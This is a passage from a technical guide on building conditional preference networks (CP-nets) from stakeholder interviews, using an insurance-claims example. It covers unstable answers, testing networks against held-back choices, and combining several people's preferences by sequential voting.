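Each of her answers determines which half of the attributes to change next, so a single mistaken answer can lead the search to the wrong parent. The designer can guard against this by testing each arrow in a context that the search did not use. For the arrow from Decider to Time, the designer can ask whether she prefers Swf or Sqf. She should prefer Sqf, and if she doesn't, either one of her answers was a mistake or Time has a second parent.

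## Handling answers that change or contradict each other

The procedures for finding parents and filling in rows assume that people answer reliably, but people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days. An interview that asks only the five row questions can't reveal this, because a wrong answer produces a different valid network. A designer can detect the problem only by asking more questions than the procedure requires.

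### How often answers change

Response stability is the share of times a person gives their most common answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Someone who picks the same option eight times out of ten has a stability of 80 percent. With two options, stability can't fall below 50 percent.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured the stability of people's judgements by asking them online which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and each person could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session. The researchers expected people to agree almost unanimously on three of these and to disagree on the other three. They shuffled the order of the features and which side each patient appeared on, which made the repeats harder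 to recognise.

The researchers recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who had answered at least half of the questions. The table shows the average percentage of answers that differed from the person's usual answer.

| Repeated comparisons | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to be uncontroversial | 0.5 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Meant to be controversial | 5 to 10 | 12 to 14 |

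In Study One, two of the three comparisons meant to be controversial were not, since 92 percent of answers favoured the same patient. The third divided people and had a departure rate of 10 percent. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 percent for controversial comparisons, but the highest rate in the detailed results is about 14 percent.

Individuals varied widely around these averages. On the controversial comparisons in Study Two, individual stability ranged from 50 to 100 percent. Only five of the 52 people answered each of the six repeated comparisons the same way every time. The departure rates might have been higher if everyone had stayed in the study, because careless participants are probably more likely to drop out.

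In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a similar experiment with more people and described each patient by eight features. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. On average, these 404 departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. The rate was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

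Neither team tested swap questions. A kidney comparison usually requires people to weigh several differences, whereas a swap question changes only one attribute, so answers to swap questions may be more stable. However, a claimant who barely cares how long the letter is could still change their answer. Unlike a claimant, the participants also had no personal stake in the decisions. A designer should therefore measure stability in a pilot with the actual questions and stakeholders.

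### Which answers are unstable

People do not seem to change their answers mainly because they rush. On the controversial comparisons in Study Two, they took 11 to 14 seconds on average to give an answer that differed from their usual one, and 9 to 10 seconds to give the rest. Misclicks also seem to explain little. Participants had to confirm each choice in a separate window, and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of cases, although some may have confirmed without reading.

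The number of differences between the patients did not explain the instability either. In one uncontroversial comparison, the patients differed in all five features, as in the controversial ones, but people gave their usual answer 99 percent of the time.

Instability was more strongly related to how close the choice was. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate an additive score for every patient. On controversial comparisons, people were less stable when the two patients had similar scores (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). This result is partly circular because the scores were estimated partly from the repeated comparisons, so splitting evenly on one of them would itself tend to make the two patients' scores similar. Keswani and colleagues estimated the scores from the other comparisons instead and still found less stability on close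 choices. People who took more features into account were also less stable.

If the same holds for swap questions, the policyholder will waver mostly on rows she cares little about, where a mistake does her little harm. The comparison between Pqf and Sqf could be an exception, because it may be a close choice and nine of the network's rankings depend on it.

Boerstler and colleagues also checked whether people's overall way of judging changed between sessions. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the predictions of each person's models. In Study Two, two models of the same person agreed on 80 percent of all possible comparisons on average. For simulated participants who followed a fixed rule, agreement was still only 89 percent, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. About half of the disagreement could therefore arise without any change in the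 person. Models of different people agreed 73 percent of the time, only slightly less than models of the same person.

### What unstable answers do to a CP-net

Suppose the policyholder gives her true answer to each swap question 86 percent of the time, which was the stability of the least stable comparisons in Study Two. Suppose also that her errors on different questions are independent. If the designer already knows the graph and asks each row question once, the chance of getting all five rows right is 0.86⁵, or 47 percent.

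The designer can improve this by asking each question several times and using the majority answer. With three askings, the majority is right if all three answers are right or exactly two are:

0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 = 0.95.

The table applies the calculation to the whole network. Finding the best outcome, Pwb, requires only the Decider row and the two rows that apply when a person decides, so the chance of getting it right is higher than for the whole network.

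| Times each question is asked | Questions | One row right | Best outcome right | All five rows right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 86% | 64% | 47% |
| 3 | 15 | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| 5 | 25 | 98% | 94% | 89% |

At ten seconds a question, 25 questions take about four minutes. The designer can also ask a third time only when the first two answers disagree. This is as accurate as always asking three times but takes about 11 questions on average instead of 15.

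Extra repetitions should go to the Decider row first. If the designer records the wrong preference there, the network reverses all 16 rankings of a person's decision against the system's, and the best outcome changes from Pwb to Sqf. A mistake in the row "when a person decides, w ≻ q" changes the best outcome to Pqb, in which a person still decides.

#### False arrows

Unstable answers cause more trouble when the designer doesn't know the graph. The procedure for trees asks a swap question in two opposite contexts and looks for a parent if the answers differ. For an attribute with no parents, the answers differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in

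2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24 percent

of cases. The search then always finds a parent, since it keeps halving the list of candidates until one is left. If a stakeholder has ten attributes and all her preferences are unconditional, the chance of a network without any false arrows is only 6 percent. For the policyholder, the procedure needs eight answers, and the chance that all eight are right is 30 percent.

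Unstable answers can also hide a real arrow. If an attribute does have a parent, the two answers should differ, but a mistake in one of them makes them agree. This also happens 24 percent of the time.

Before drawing an arrow, the designer should repeat both questions. Suppose that one attribute in five has a parent, and that a preference that depends on a parent is equally likely to reverse in either direction. When the two answers differ, the chance that the attribute has a parent is then only 44 percent. If the stakeholder repeats both answers, the chance rises to 83 percent.

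#### False circles

A single mistake can also make the policyholder's answers circular. Consider the four swap questions about Decider and Time, with Reasons left out. If she answers three of them correctly but says she prefers Sw to Pw, her answers are

Pw ≻ Pq ≻ Sq ≻ Sw ≻ Pw,

the same circle that showed how a cyclic network can contradict itself. With 14 percent errors, about 9 percent of such interviews would produce a circle. A designer who sees one can't tell from the circle itself which answer is wrong, because reversing any of the four would remove it.

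### When repetition does not help

These calculations assume that errors are independent and equally likely for every person and question, but people differ. Suppose half of the stakeholders always give their true answer and the other half depart from it 28 percent of the time. The average error rate is still 14 percent, but a person in the unreliable half has a 19 percent chance of getting all five rows right if each question is asked once, 35 percent if it is asked three times and 48 percent if it is asked five times. A designer should therefore look at each person's stability as well as the average.

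Some errors recur every time the designer asks the same question. If the policyholder thinks "within a week" means that she will wait exactly seven days, her answers will be consistent but wrong. The designer should therefore ask her to explain the options in her own words.

Errors in answers repeated within one session may also share a cause. A claimant who has just argued with a call centre may choose the system three times in a row, and one who remembers her previous answer may repeat it. Spreading the repetitions over several days makes the errors more independent, but people drop out. Only 29 of the 82 people in Study Two answered all 600 questions. A short second interview on another day is probably a better compromise than a long series of sessions.

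One misunderstanding can also affect several rows. If the policyholder overlooks the words "the system decides", she is likely to get both Time and Reasons wrong in that part of the interview.

Taking a majority vote assumes that there is a single true answer. If the policyholder has no preference, repeating the question only measures an even split more precisely. If she has changed her mind, the majority may reflect a view she no longer holds.

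### Finding out why an answer changed

The right response to a changed answer depends on why it changed. The table lists five causes, each with an example and a question that helps to identify it.

| Cause | Example | Follow-up question | If confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | She read "same day" as "within a week" | "Did you misread or mistype either answer?" | Correct the answer |
| Indifference | She doesn't mind how long a person's letter is | "Would you mind if the insurer picked for you?" | Record no preference |
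| Missing attribute | She pictured a small claim on Monday and a large one on Thursday | "What sort of claim did you have in mind each time?" | Add the attribute and ask again for each value |
| Change of mind | Since Monday, a hasty decision has cost her neighbour money | "Has anything changed your view since last time?" | Ask which answer she now wants to count |
| Conditional preference | A person decided in one question and the system in the other | "Does your answer depend on who decides?" | Repeat both questions, then add the arrow |

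In a conditional preference, the answer depends on another attribute that is already on the designer's list. An answer can also depend on an attribute missing from the list, such as the size of the claim. If the designer adds that attribute, it becomes an ordinary parent in the CP-net.

Indifference is easy to confuse with being unable to compare two options. To tell them apart, the designer can add a small advantage to one option, such as a direct phone number in the letter, and later move it to the other. If the policyholder was indifferent, she should choose whichever letter has the number. If she can't decide either time, the two letters probably differ in ways she can't weigh against each other. The row should not contain a strict order whether she is indifferent or unable to compare the letters. The designer can safely record a tie for Reasons, but not for Decider, because other preferences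 depend on Decider.

People can't always explain why they answered as they did. Someone who pressed the wrong button may invent a reason when the interviewer points out that two answers differ, and someone who was indifferent may feel obliged to choose between them. The designer should therefore tell participants that differing answers are common and avoid asking which one was wrong.

Asking her again later can then test her explanation. If she really changed her mind, she should keep giving the new answer. If an attribute was missing, her answers should become stable once the question states its value. If she is indifferent, she will probably keep wavering. Two or three such questions provide better evidence than her explanation alone.

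### Algorithms that tolerate wrong and missing answers

Learning algorithms can handle some errors automatically, but each makes its own assumptions about them. Alanazi and colleagues assume that the person gives a wrong answer or no answer to certain questions, and that the designer doesn't know which ones. They also assume that the person responds to a question the same way each time, so repeating it doesn't help.

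They ask similar questions instead. Two swap questions are neighbours if they concern the same attribute and their contexts differ in one other attribute. With ten attributes, every swap question has nine neighbours. If no attribute has more than one parent, at least eight of these nine have the same true answer as the original question, because only a change to the parent can change the answer. A majority vote among the neighbours can therefore replace the doubtful answer.

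For ten attributes, Alanazi and colleagues prove that this method finds the exact tree if no group of nine neighbours contains more than two wrong answers. If answers can be missing but never wrong, the method still works with up to six of the nine missing. Since any answer might be wrong, the designer has to replace each of the procedure's 56 questions with nine others, or 504 in total, which would take 84 minutes. Missing answers take less time to handle, because only the questions that got no answer need a vote.

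The guarantee requires more than 2k + 2 attributes, where k is the largest number of parents an attribute can have. For a tree, k is 1, so at least five attributes are needed, and the claims example has only three. In that example, the question about Time when a person decides and gives full reasons has two neighbours. The policyholder should answer "a week" to the one that changes the reasons and "the same day" to the one that changes the decider, so the vote is a tie.

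Alanazi and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the exact network if too many questions are affected. In a tree with three attributes, two affected questions can be enough. If the policyholder refuses to answer both questions about timing for the case where the system decides, her other answers cannot fill in that row. With ten attributes, it takes 256 affected questions in a tree, but only one if an attribute may depend on all the others. These are worst cases, in which the most damaging questions are affected, and people's mistakes may do less harm. Still, the results show why limiting the number of parents makes errors easier to correct.

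Other researchers settle for a network that is approximately right. In *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences*, Labernia, Yger and colleagues (2018) present an algorithm that allows for contradictory answers while it searches for each attribute's parents. They tested it on simulated and real data. Allowing for contradictions at this stage makes sense because they may result from a mistake or from a parent that the algorithm has yet to find.

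Labernia and other colleagues had earlier developed an online algorithm, which updates the network as new swap comparisons arrive. Alanazi and colleagues describe it as learning the overall preferences of a group and treating each member's departures from them as noise. Its developers proved that it closely approximates the group's network and tested it with random errors. Treating departures as noise is reasonable if people differ only in small, random ways. But if a third of claimants consistently prefer the system to a person, the algorithm would treat their preference as an error. An insurer should use this method only after checking that the departures don't come from the same people each time.

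*Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Inconsistent Examples* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2014) addresses circular preferences, which it attributes to randomness in people's behaviour and errors in recording it. According to Alanazi and colleagues, the method learns the preference graph over whole outcomes directly, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so it suits only small networks.

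Answers can be free of circles and still be wrong. For example, a mistake in one row of the policyholder's Time table creates no circle. Circles can come from noise, but someone's preferences can also be circular for a reason the attributes don't capture. When the stakeholder is available, the designer can ask the questions in the circle again before using a program to choose which answer to discard.

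### Checking answers against reasons

Repeating a question can show that an answer is unstable, but not what the person was trying to achieve. A designer can learn more by asking for a reason with each answer. Suppose the policyholder chooses a same-day answer from a person but writes, "He should take his time over the file." Her choice and her reason conflict, and the designer can ask about this in the same session.

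Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, studied conflicting answers in an energy policy survey in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them gave at least one written reason. For each person, the researchers wanted to rank five values, including cost-effectiveness, protecting the landscape and letting residents decide for themselves.

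They compared several ways of doing this. One used only the points, on the assumption that anyone who supports a policy also supports the values usually associated with it. Another counted how often the person mentioned each value in their reasons. A combined method started from the points but gave priority to the reasons when the two conflicted. For example, if someone supported a policy associated with two values but mentioned only the one ranked lower by their points, the method stopped counting the other value for that policy.

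Two human evaluators read some of the participants' choices and reasons and judged which values mattered more to the participants. On the comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the method that used only the points. The method that used only the reasons did almost as well as the combined one.

This advantage arose partly because the researchers initially associated cost-effectiveness with all six policies, so ranking the values by points alone put it first or tied for first for every participant. The evaluators also agreed on only 45 percent of the 269 comparisons they both judged, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. The study therefore supports collecting reasons, but it doesn't show how much more accurately reasons reveal what people value than points alone.

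Liscio and colleagues prioritise people's reasons over their choices because they follow Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If someone's choice rests on such deliberation, their explanation should include the values behind it. They acknowledge Jonathan Haidt's opposing view that moral choices come from intuition rather than deliberation, though they don't try to model moral choices in general. If Haidt is right, a fluent explanation may be a justification that the person thought of after choosing. When a choice and a reason conflict, a designer should therefore ask another question rather than assume that the reason is more reliable.

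The researchers suggest that a program could first ask the people whose reasons and choices conflict most. It would check whether it had interpreted their reasons correctly, since a conflict may come from a misinterpretation. If the interpretation was correct, people could reconsider their choices or add to their reasons. In a test, this order was no better than choosing people at random. The researchers simulated the follow-up with labels from the finished survey and did not contact the participants again, so it remains unclear how people would respond. A designer with only a few stakeholders can ask everyone whose answers conflict.

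### A mistake or a change of mind?

A system that takes a majority vote over a person's answers treats changed answers as mistakes, while one that always follows the latest answer treats them as revisions. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a legitimate change, such as one that results from reflection, but ignore one caused by tiredness or inattention. They found it hard to distinguish these two kinds of change from the choices alone.

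One study sorted participants by whether their answers to repeated comparisons were stable and whether models trained on their separate sessions agreed. Participants who were stable on both measures gradually relied on fewer features, and their choices are compatible with two explanations. They may have become tired and taken a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers would better represent their considered views. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers would.

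In the group that was unstable in both ways, the importance of the features changed considerably between sessions. Models trained on these people's choices had higher error rates than those for the stable group, by up to 16 percentage points. In three of four tests, errors also became more frequent as time passed after training. Before using an old network, an insurer should therefore ask stakeholders, particularly those whose answers varied, to review it. Both kidney studies covered only about two weeks, so they can't show how long a network remains valid.

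The order of the answers provides some evidence. Suppose the policyholder answers the same question about Time in five sessions:

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible change of mind | w | w | w | q | q |
| Probably noise | w | q | w | w | q |

A majority vote gives w in both cases. If each answer instead has 80 percent of the weight of the next one, q wins in the top row by 1.80 to 1.56, and w wins in the bottom row by 1.85 to 1.51. If each answer had only half the weight of the next, the latest answer would always win, even if it was a mistake.

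The pattern in the top row could come from mistakes rather than a change of mind. If the policyholder always preferred w and made two independent mistakes in five sessions, the chance that both fell in the last two sessions would be one in ten. The designer should show her the answers and ask whether her view has changed.

If she says her preference has changed, and she understands what she is choosing, her new answer should normally replace the old one. The interview is meant to find out what she wants, and she may have learned something since the first session, perhaps from the questions. Requiring her to justify every revision would favour her first answer. But if she revised her answer just after losing a claim, it makes sense to ask again a few weeks later before changing a system that handles other people's claims.

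Indifference also has different consequences when stakeholders judge other people's cases. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who can't choose between two kidney patients may be indifferent, but the patients are not. Similarly, an employee may not care whether claimants get full reasons, while the claimants care a great deal. The designer should record the employee's indifference without assuming the choice is unimportant.

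For each row, the designer should keep the date and context of every answer, and any explanation the stakeholder gave. The designer can then tell a row with five matching answers over two sessions from one where the answers split three to two, although both appear as w ≻ q in the table. If the stakeholder later revises an answer, the designer can also use the record to find which rows and arrows depended on it.

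## Testing the network against a person's other choices

A network built from stable, consistent answers can still misrepresent the preferences of the person who gave them. The policyholder's network comes from five swap questions, but it also ranks 14 pairs of outcomes that differ in two or three attributes. A claims system will often have to choose between such outcomes, so the designer should ask her about some of these pairs and compare her answers with the network's rankings.

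### Holding back comparisons

Before building the network, the designer sets some comparisons aside and doesn't use them to fill in rows or draw arrows. Most of them should differ in several attributes. A dominance query then gives the network's prediction for each pair. The prediction is right if she prefers the outcome that the network ranks higher, and wrong if she prefers the other. If no chain connects the two outcomes, the pair is unranked. Two measures summarise the counts:

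coverage = (right + wrong) / all pairs tested

accuracy = right / (right + wrong)

The designer should report successes, errors and unranked pairs separately, because an unranked pair is neither a success nor an error. The policyholder's tables don't rank Pwf against Pqb, so either choice is compatible with them. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50 percent. The highest achievable accuracy depends on how consistently she answers when a question is repeated, since even a perfect network can't predict answers that vary at random.

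The designer can't use the same comparison both to build the network and to test it. If the designer corrects a row after a wrong prediction, they need new pairs to test the corrected network.

One person can rarely answer enough questions to measure the network's accuracy precisely. If 16 of 20 predictions are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. For a single stakeholder, the designer therefore learns more from which predictions are wrong than from the percentage that are right.

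### Testing a row and testing a chain

The swap question Pqf against Sqf tests the Decider row in the circumstances where it is most likely to fail. It counts as a test only if the designer filled in the row from a different question, such as Pwb against Swb. If the policyholder chooses Sqf and gives the same answer when asked again, the row is wrong.

Pqf and Swb differ in all three attributes. The network ranks Pqf higher because of a chain:

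Pqf ≻ Sqf ≻ Sqb ≻ Swb

This prediction depends on three rows and on the assumption that her preferences are transitive. If she chooses Swb, the designer can ask about each link to find which one she rejects. If she confirms all three, the problem lies in how she compares outcomes that differ in several ways, or she pictured something that the descriptions left out.

If she chooses Pqf, the designer can't conclude that the Decider row is right. Swb is the system at its worst, so even a claimant who prefers Sqf to Pqf might prefer Pqf to Swb. A correct row also doesn't guarantee that she will choose as the chain predicts when she sees three differences at once. The designer should therefore ask both questions.

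### Why a network that ranks few pairs can look accurate

Suppose the policyholder's five rows are correct and she answers all 16 comparisons that differ in two or three attributes. The table shows how four models would do.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unranked | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decider row alone | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0% | undefined |
| Three rows without conditions | 6 | 1 | 9 | 44% | 86% |
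| "Any decision by a person is better" | 12 | 0 | 4 | 75% | 100% |
| Her five rows | 14 | 0 | 2 | 88% | 100% |

The Decider row alone makes no mistakes because it ranks none of these pairs.

A designer would get the second model by asking every question about Time and Reasons for cases where a person decides, then assuming the answers always hold. It contains P ≻ S, w ≻ q and b ≻ f, so it is wrong about both timing and reasons whenever the system decides. Yet it makes only one wrong prediction, that Swb is better than Sqf, because it leaves most of the pairs unranked. The 12 swap questions would reveal its errors more clearly, since it gets four of them wrong.

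The third model is a simple rule that ignores timing and reasons. It does almost as well as the full network because in 12 of the 16 pairs, a person decides in one option and the system decides in the other. The other four pairs have the same decider in both options, and her network leaves two of them unranked. A model could therefore score high on these comparisons just by having the right priority for Decider. To test the other rows, the designer should include swap questions in new contexts and pairs with the same decider. Reporting how a simple rule does on the same pairs also helps.

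### Testing on past choices

An insurer with records of claimants' choices might use those as the test. Allen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling*, argue that predicting past choices isn't enough to validate a model of preferences, and that researchers also need controlled experiments with people. They name three pitfalls of relying on existing data, all of which could affect the insurer:

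- Cleaning the data can introduce bias. If the insurer deletes the records of claimants who changed their minds on the form, it may remove the people whom the network describes worst.
- A correlation may not reflect a cause. Claimants with small claims may choose the system because the form preselects it for them, and not because they prefer it.
- The data may come from a different context. Choices that people made when a person took three months to reply don't show what they would choose if a person took a week.

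Allen and colleagues also design an experiment to test whether people's preferences are consistent with a given model, and discuss the statistical, psychological and ethical difficulties.

### Networks that people drew themselves

Researchers have rarely run such experiments with CP-nets. In *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability* (2013), Michael and Papageorgiou described their work as the first empirical investigation of an algorithm for learning CP-nets, 14 years after the networks were introduced. Earlier work supporting such algorithms, including Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou's *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* (2009), was theoretical.

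A master's dissertation at the Open University of Cyprus tested more directly whether CP-nets describe people's preferences. In *Αναπαράσταση πραγματικών προτιμήσεων χρηστών σε δίκτυα προτιμήσεων υπό συνθήκη*, Ζήτης (Zitis, 2018) asked 12 people to draw networks of their own preferences about cars. The screen already showed eight two-valued attributes, including colour, roof type and price class, and the participants added the arrows and filled in the tables.

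They then saw photographs of 20 cars in pairs, with the attribute values printed above, and clicked on the car they preferred. Each of the 190 pairs appeared twice, with the cars' positions swapped the second time. Zitis discarded a pair if the person chose a different car the second time, which left 1,967 of the 2,280 pairs.

| | Right | Wrong | Unranked | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
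| All 12 people | 441 | 289 | 1,237 | 37% | 60% |
| Most accurate network | 53 | 10 | 101 | 38% | 84% |
| Least accurate network | 31 | 34 | 92 | 41% | 48% |

Ten of the 12 networks did better than guessing, but most only slightly. The closing chapter reports agreement of up to 68 percent, which doesn't match the dissertation's tables.

Random slips explain few of the wrong predictions. People changed their answer on 14 percent of the pairs, which is what we would expect if each answer had a 7 percent chance of being a slip. If slips are independent, people would have slipped both times on fewer than one in a hundred of the pairs they answered consistently. But the networks mispredicted 40 percent of the pairs they ranked.

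Zitis suggests several other explanations. CP-nets may not be expressive enough, or the participants may not have understood how to draw them. Networks with more arrows tended to make more wrong predictions (a correlation of 0.41), which could mean that some people drew arrows incorrectly, although with 12 people it could also be chance. Some cars also appeared repeatedly in the wrong predictions, and Zitis thinks people often chose a car because they found it attractive in its photograph. If so, the networks lacked an attribute that mattered.

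The low coverage may also be due to the program's restricted form of inference. The program didn't search for every chain, so it may have left pairs unranked that a full dominance query would have ranked.

This is a student's study of 12 people he knew through work, all but one aged between 18 and 25, so its percentages are weak evidence about stakeholders in general. The participants also described their preferences directly, and swap questions might have produced better networks. But the study shows that even with two weeks to complete the experiment and unlimited corrections to the tables, people can draw a network of their own preferences and still often choose differently from what it implies.

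Zitis also summarises earlier experiments by Elena Papageorgiou, in which an algorithm learned networks from choices. The algorithm did considerably worse with people's choices than with simulated ones. When people took part a second time, they didn't make the same choices. The results improved when Papageorgiou used only the consistent choices.

### Whether people mean "all else equal"

A network can also fail because the designer misunderstood what someone said. In *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics* (2009), da Silva Neves and Kaci compared four readings of statements such as "I prefer fish to meat". Thirty psychology students ranked eight menus, each with fish or meat, red or white wine, and ice cream or cake. They also answered 31 pairwise comparisons. From these answers, the researchers derived three to seven general statements for each student,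 then used each reading to turn the statements into a ranking of the menus.

The table shows how often each reading made a student's statements contradictory. It also shows how many ranks the resulting order differed from the student's own, first for the student's favourite menu and then on average for all the menus the student ranked.

| Reading | Meaning of "I prefer fish to meat" | Contradictory | Distance, favourite | Distance, all menus |
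|---|---|---|---|---|
| All else equal | A fish menu is better than a meat menu with the same wine and dessert | 37% | 1.50 | 2.44 |
| Strong | Every fish menu is better than every meat menu | 10% | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Pessimistic | At least one meat menu is worse than every fish menu | 0% | 0.62 | 2.54 |
| Optimistic | At least one fish menu is better than every meat menu | 0% | 0.55 | 2.53 |

Da Silva Neves and Kaci conclude that the optimistic and pessimistic readings are psychologically more plausible than the other two. However, their results are weaker evidence against the "all else equal" reading than they seem. If someone prefers every fish menu to every meat menu, they also prefer fish when the wine and dessert are the same. Any ranking that satisfies the strong reading therefore satisfies the "all else equal" reading too, so the "all else equal" reading can't produce more contradictions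 from the same statements. Da Silva Neves and Kaci don't explain why they report 37 percent for it and 10 percent for the strong reading.

The distance from the favourite menu has a different problem, because vague rankings score well on it. A reading that ranked all eight menus joint first would get a perfect score of zero. Over all the menus, the four readings differ by at most 0.1 of a rank, and the "all else equal" reading is slightly ahead.

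The study tested ways of interpreting statements, not CP-nets, but it shows how much depends on the interpretation. Suppose the policyholder says, "I'd rather have a person decide." On the optimistic reading, this could mean only that Pwb is better than anything the system can offer. It would then imply nothing about whether she prefers Pqf to Sqf, so a designer who entered P ≻ S as a row would be adding a preference she never expressed.

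In free conversation, people say things that are even harder to turn into rows. In *A Simple Experiment to Guide the Design of a Preference Model* (Armengol and Puyol-Gruart, 2015), five volunteers described their taste in films in their own words. Some gave rankings, some named favourites without comparing them with anything, and one said that Woody Allen is a good director "most of the time". A preference table cannot record "most of the time" unless the designer finds out what the exceptions depend on.

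Two of the same volunteer's statements also seemed to contradict each other. He liked films by certain directors, including Hitchcock, much better with Grace Kelly, and thrillers much better with Cary Grant or Sean Connery. The researchers took the first statement to rank *To Catch a Thief* above *North by Northwest* and the second to rank them the other way round, so they dropped the first. But their table wrongly lists James Stewart, instead of Cary Grant, as the star of *To Catch a Thief*. With Grant as the star, the film fits both statements, and they no longer conflict over these two films.

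They made another mistake with his preference for comedies and musicals over thrillers and adventure films. Their formula puts comedies and thrillers above adventure films and musicals, and the resulting order has *Cabaret* in the last group. He would probably have noticed this if someone had read the formula back to him in plain words.

### Showing the network to the person

*Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) describes how to build such corrections into the process. A program learns a model from a person's choices and shows it to her as a diagram. She comments on it, the program revises the model, and they repeat this until she decides to stop. The diagrams include CP-nets, although the paper gives the details for lexicographic models.

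Most stakeholders will find sentences easier to check than tables. The designer could read each row of the policyholder's tables aloud as a sentence, such as "If a person decides, you would rather wait a week than hear the same day." The policyholder should also hear some of the consequences of those rows, particularly ones she may not expect, such as "You would rather have a hasty answer from a person than the best the system can offer. Is that right?"

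She may approve the network only because she assumes that the program knows better or wants to finish the interview. Many of the predictions were wrong even for the Cypriot participants, who had drawn their networks themselves. Her approval therefore can't replace held-back comparisons, which she should answer before she sees the network so that it can't influence her choices.

The designer can check how carefully the person reads by making one of five sentences wrong, telling her so, and asking her to find it. This is only a rough check, because someone who guesses will be right one time in five. But if she misses the mistake, her approval of the other four sentences means little. The designer should show her the correct sentence afterwards.

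Her corrections need testing too. She may object to a row because it sounds odd when stated generally, but still choose as it predicts in an actual comparison. The designer should put the corrected row to her as a swap question in at least two contexts.

### When to stop

The right response to a failed test depends on the kind of failure.

| What happens | What to do next |
|---|---|
| She contradicts a row | Ask again. If she repeats the answer, ask the same swap question in other contexts and look for a missing parent. |
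| She contradicts a chain | Ask about each link. If one fails, correct that row. |
| She confirms every link but still rejects the chain | Ask what she pictured. If the descriptions are complete and she keeps all her answers, her preferences are circular and neither a CP-net nor a score can represent them. |
| Several failures share something the descriptions omit | Add it as an attribute and repeat the questions it may affect. |
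| The network leaves pairs unranked that the system must choose between | Ask which attribute matters more, and use a model that can record the answer. |
| Each round of corrections adds more arrows | Look for an attribute that explains them, or choose another model. |

The designer can stop testing when the network ranks every pair of options the system will have to choose between and correctly predicts a new set of the person's choices, apart from any she reverses when asked again. Isolated reversals of this kind are no reason to change the network. If the network still predicts her choices no better than a simple rule after two rounds of corrections, a CP-net is probably the wrong model for her.

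The designer should set these limits before the first test, because a poor network will eventually pass if the tests continue. A network that is 80 percent accurate has an 11 percent chance of predicting all ten comparisons in a set correctly, but a 43 percent chance of doing so at least once in five sets. Anyone who reports a successful test should therefore report how many sets came before it.

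## Combining the preferences of several stakeholders

A network that predicts one person's choices tells an insurer how to handle that person's disputes. The insurer needs a policy for everyone, though, and stakeholders with clear and stable preferences may still want different things. Suppose it asks three people about Decider and Reasons, leaving out Time:

| | Decider | Reasons if a person decides | Reasons if the system decides | Best outcome |
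|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | P ≻ S | b ≻ f | f ≻ b | Pb |
| Garage owner | S ≻ P | f ≻ b | f ≻ b | Sf |
| Accountant | S ≻ P | b ≻ f | b ≻ f | Sb |

The policyholder has the same preferences as before. The garage owner expects the system to pay him sooner and wants full reasons so he can see which repairs the insurer covered. The insurer's accountant wants the system and brief reasons because both cost less.

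### Why merging networks is harder than counting votes

The simplest procedure is to ask each person for their best outcome and count the votes on each attribute separately. The system wins by two votes to one, and so do brief reasons, which gives Sb. This is the policyholder's worst outcome, even though she voted for brief reasons, because she wants them only if a person decides. If the system decides, she and the garage owner both want full reasons.

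Suppose instead that the three vote on Decider first and then, knowing the result, on Reasons. The system wins again, but full reasons now win by two to one. The result is Sf, which two of the three prefer to Sb.

Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, describe a town where separate votes lead to an even worse outcome. Five residents vote on whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court. Two most want only the pool, two most want only the court, and all four rank building both last. The fifth most wants both. If everyone votes on each facility according to their favourite plan, the pool and the court get three votes each, and the town builds both.

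Voting on complete outcomes would avoid this problem, but ten attributes produce far too many outcomes to rank. If people name only their favourites, every vote may go to a different outcome, as already happens with the three stakeholders here.

CP-nets also make combining preferences harder because they leave some pairs unranked. The accountant's tables do not rank Sf against Pb, since Sf has the decider he wants and Pb has the letter he wants. The policyholder prefers Pb and the garage owner prefers Sf, so the accountant has the deciding vote, but nobody has asked him which of the two he prefers.

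If he prefers Sf, then Sf is a Condorcet winner, an outcome that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. If he prefers Pb, the majorities form a cycle in which Pb beats Sf, Sf beats Sb, and Sb beats Pb, each by two to one. Each person's answers are consistent, so asking the questions again would not remove this cycle, though it might remove one in a single person's answers.

### Voting on one attribute at a time

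Lang and Xia studied sequential voting, in which the group settles one attribute and announces the result before voting on the next. It works properly if the attributes can be ordered so that nobody's preference about an attribute depends on a later one. Voting on Decider before Reasons meets this condition for all three stakeholders. The only arrow in the policyholder's CP-net runs from Decider to Reasons, and the other two CP-nets have no arrows, so any order would work for them.

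The stakeholders' graphs therefore don't have to match. The designer can draw everyone's arrows in one graph, and if it has no cycle, a suitable order exists. If several orders fit, they all give the same result. The order may also be obvious from the decision itself, since the insurer has to choose who decides before anyone writes the letter.

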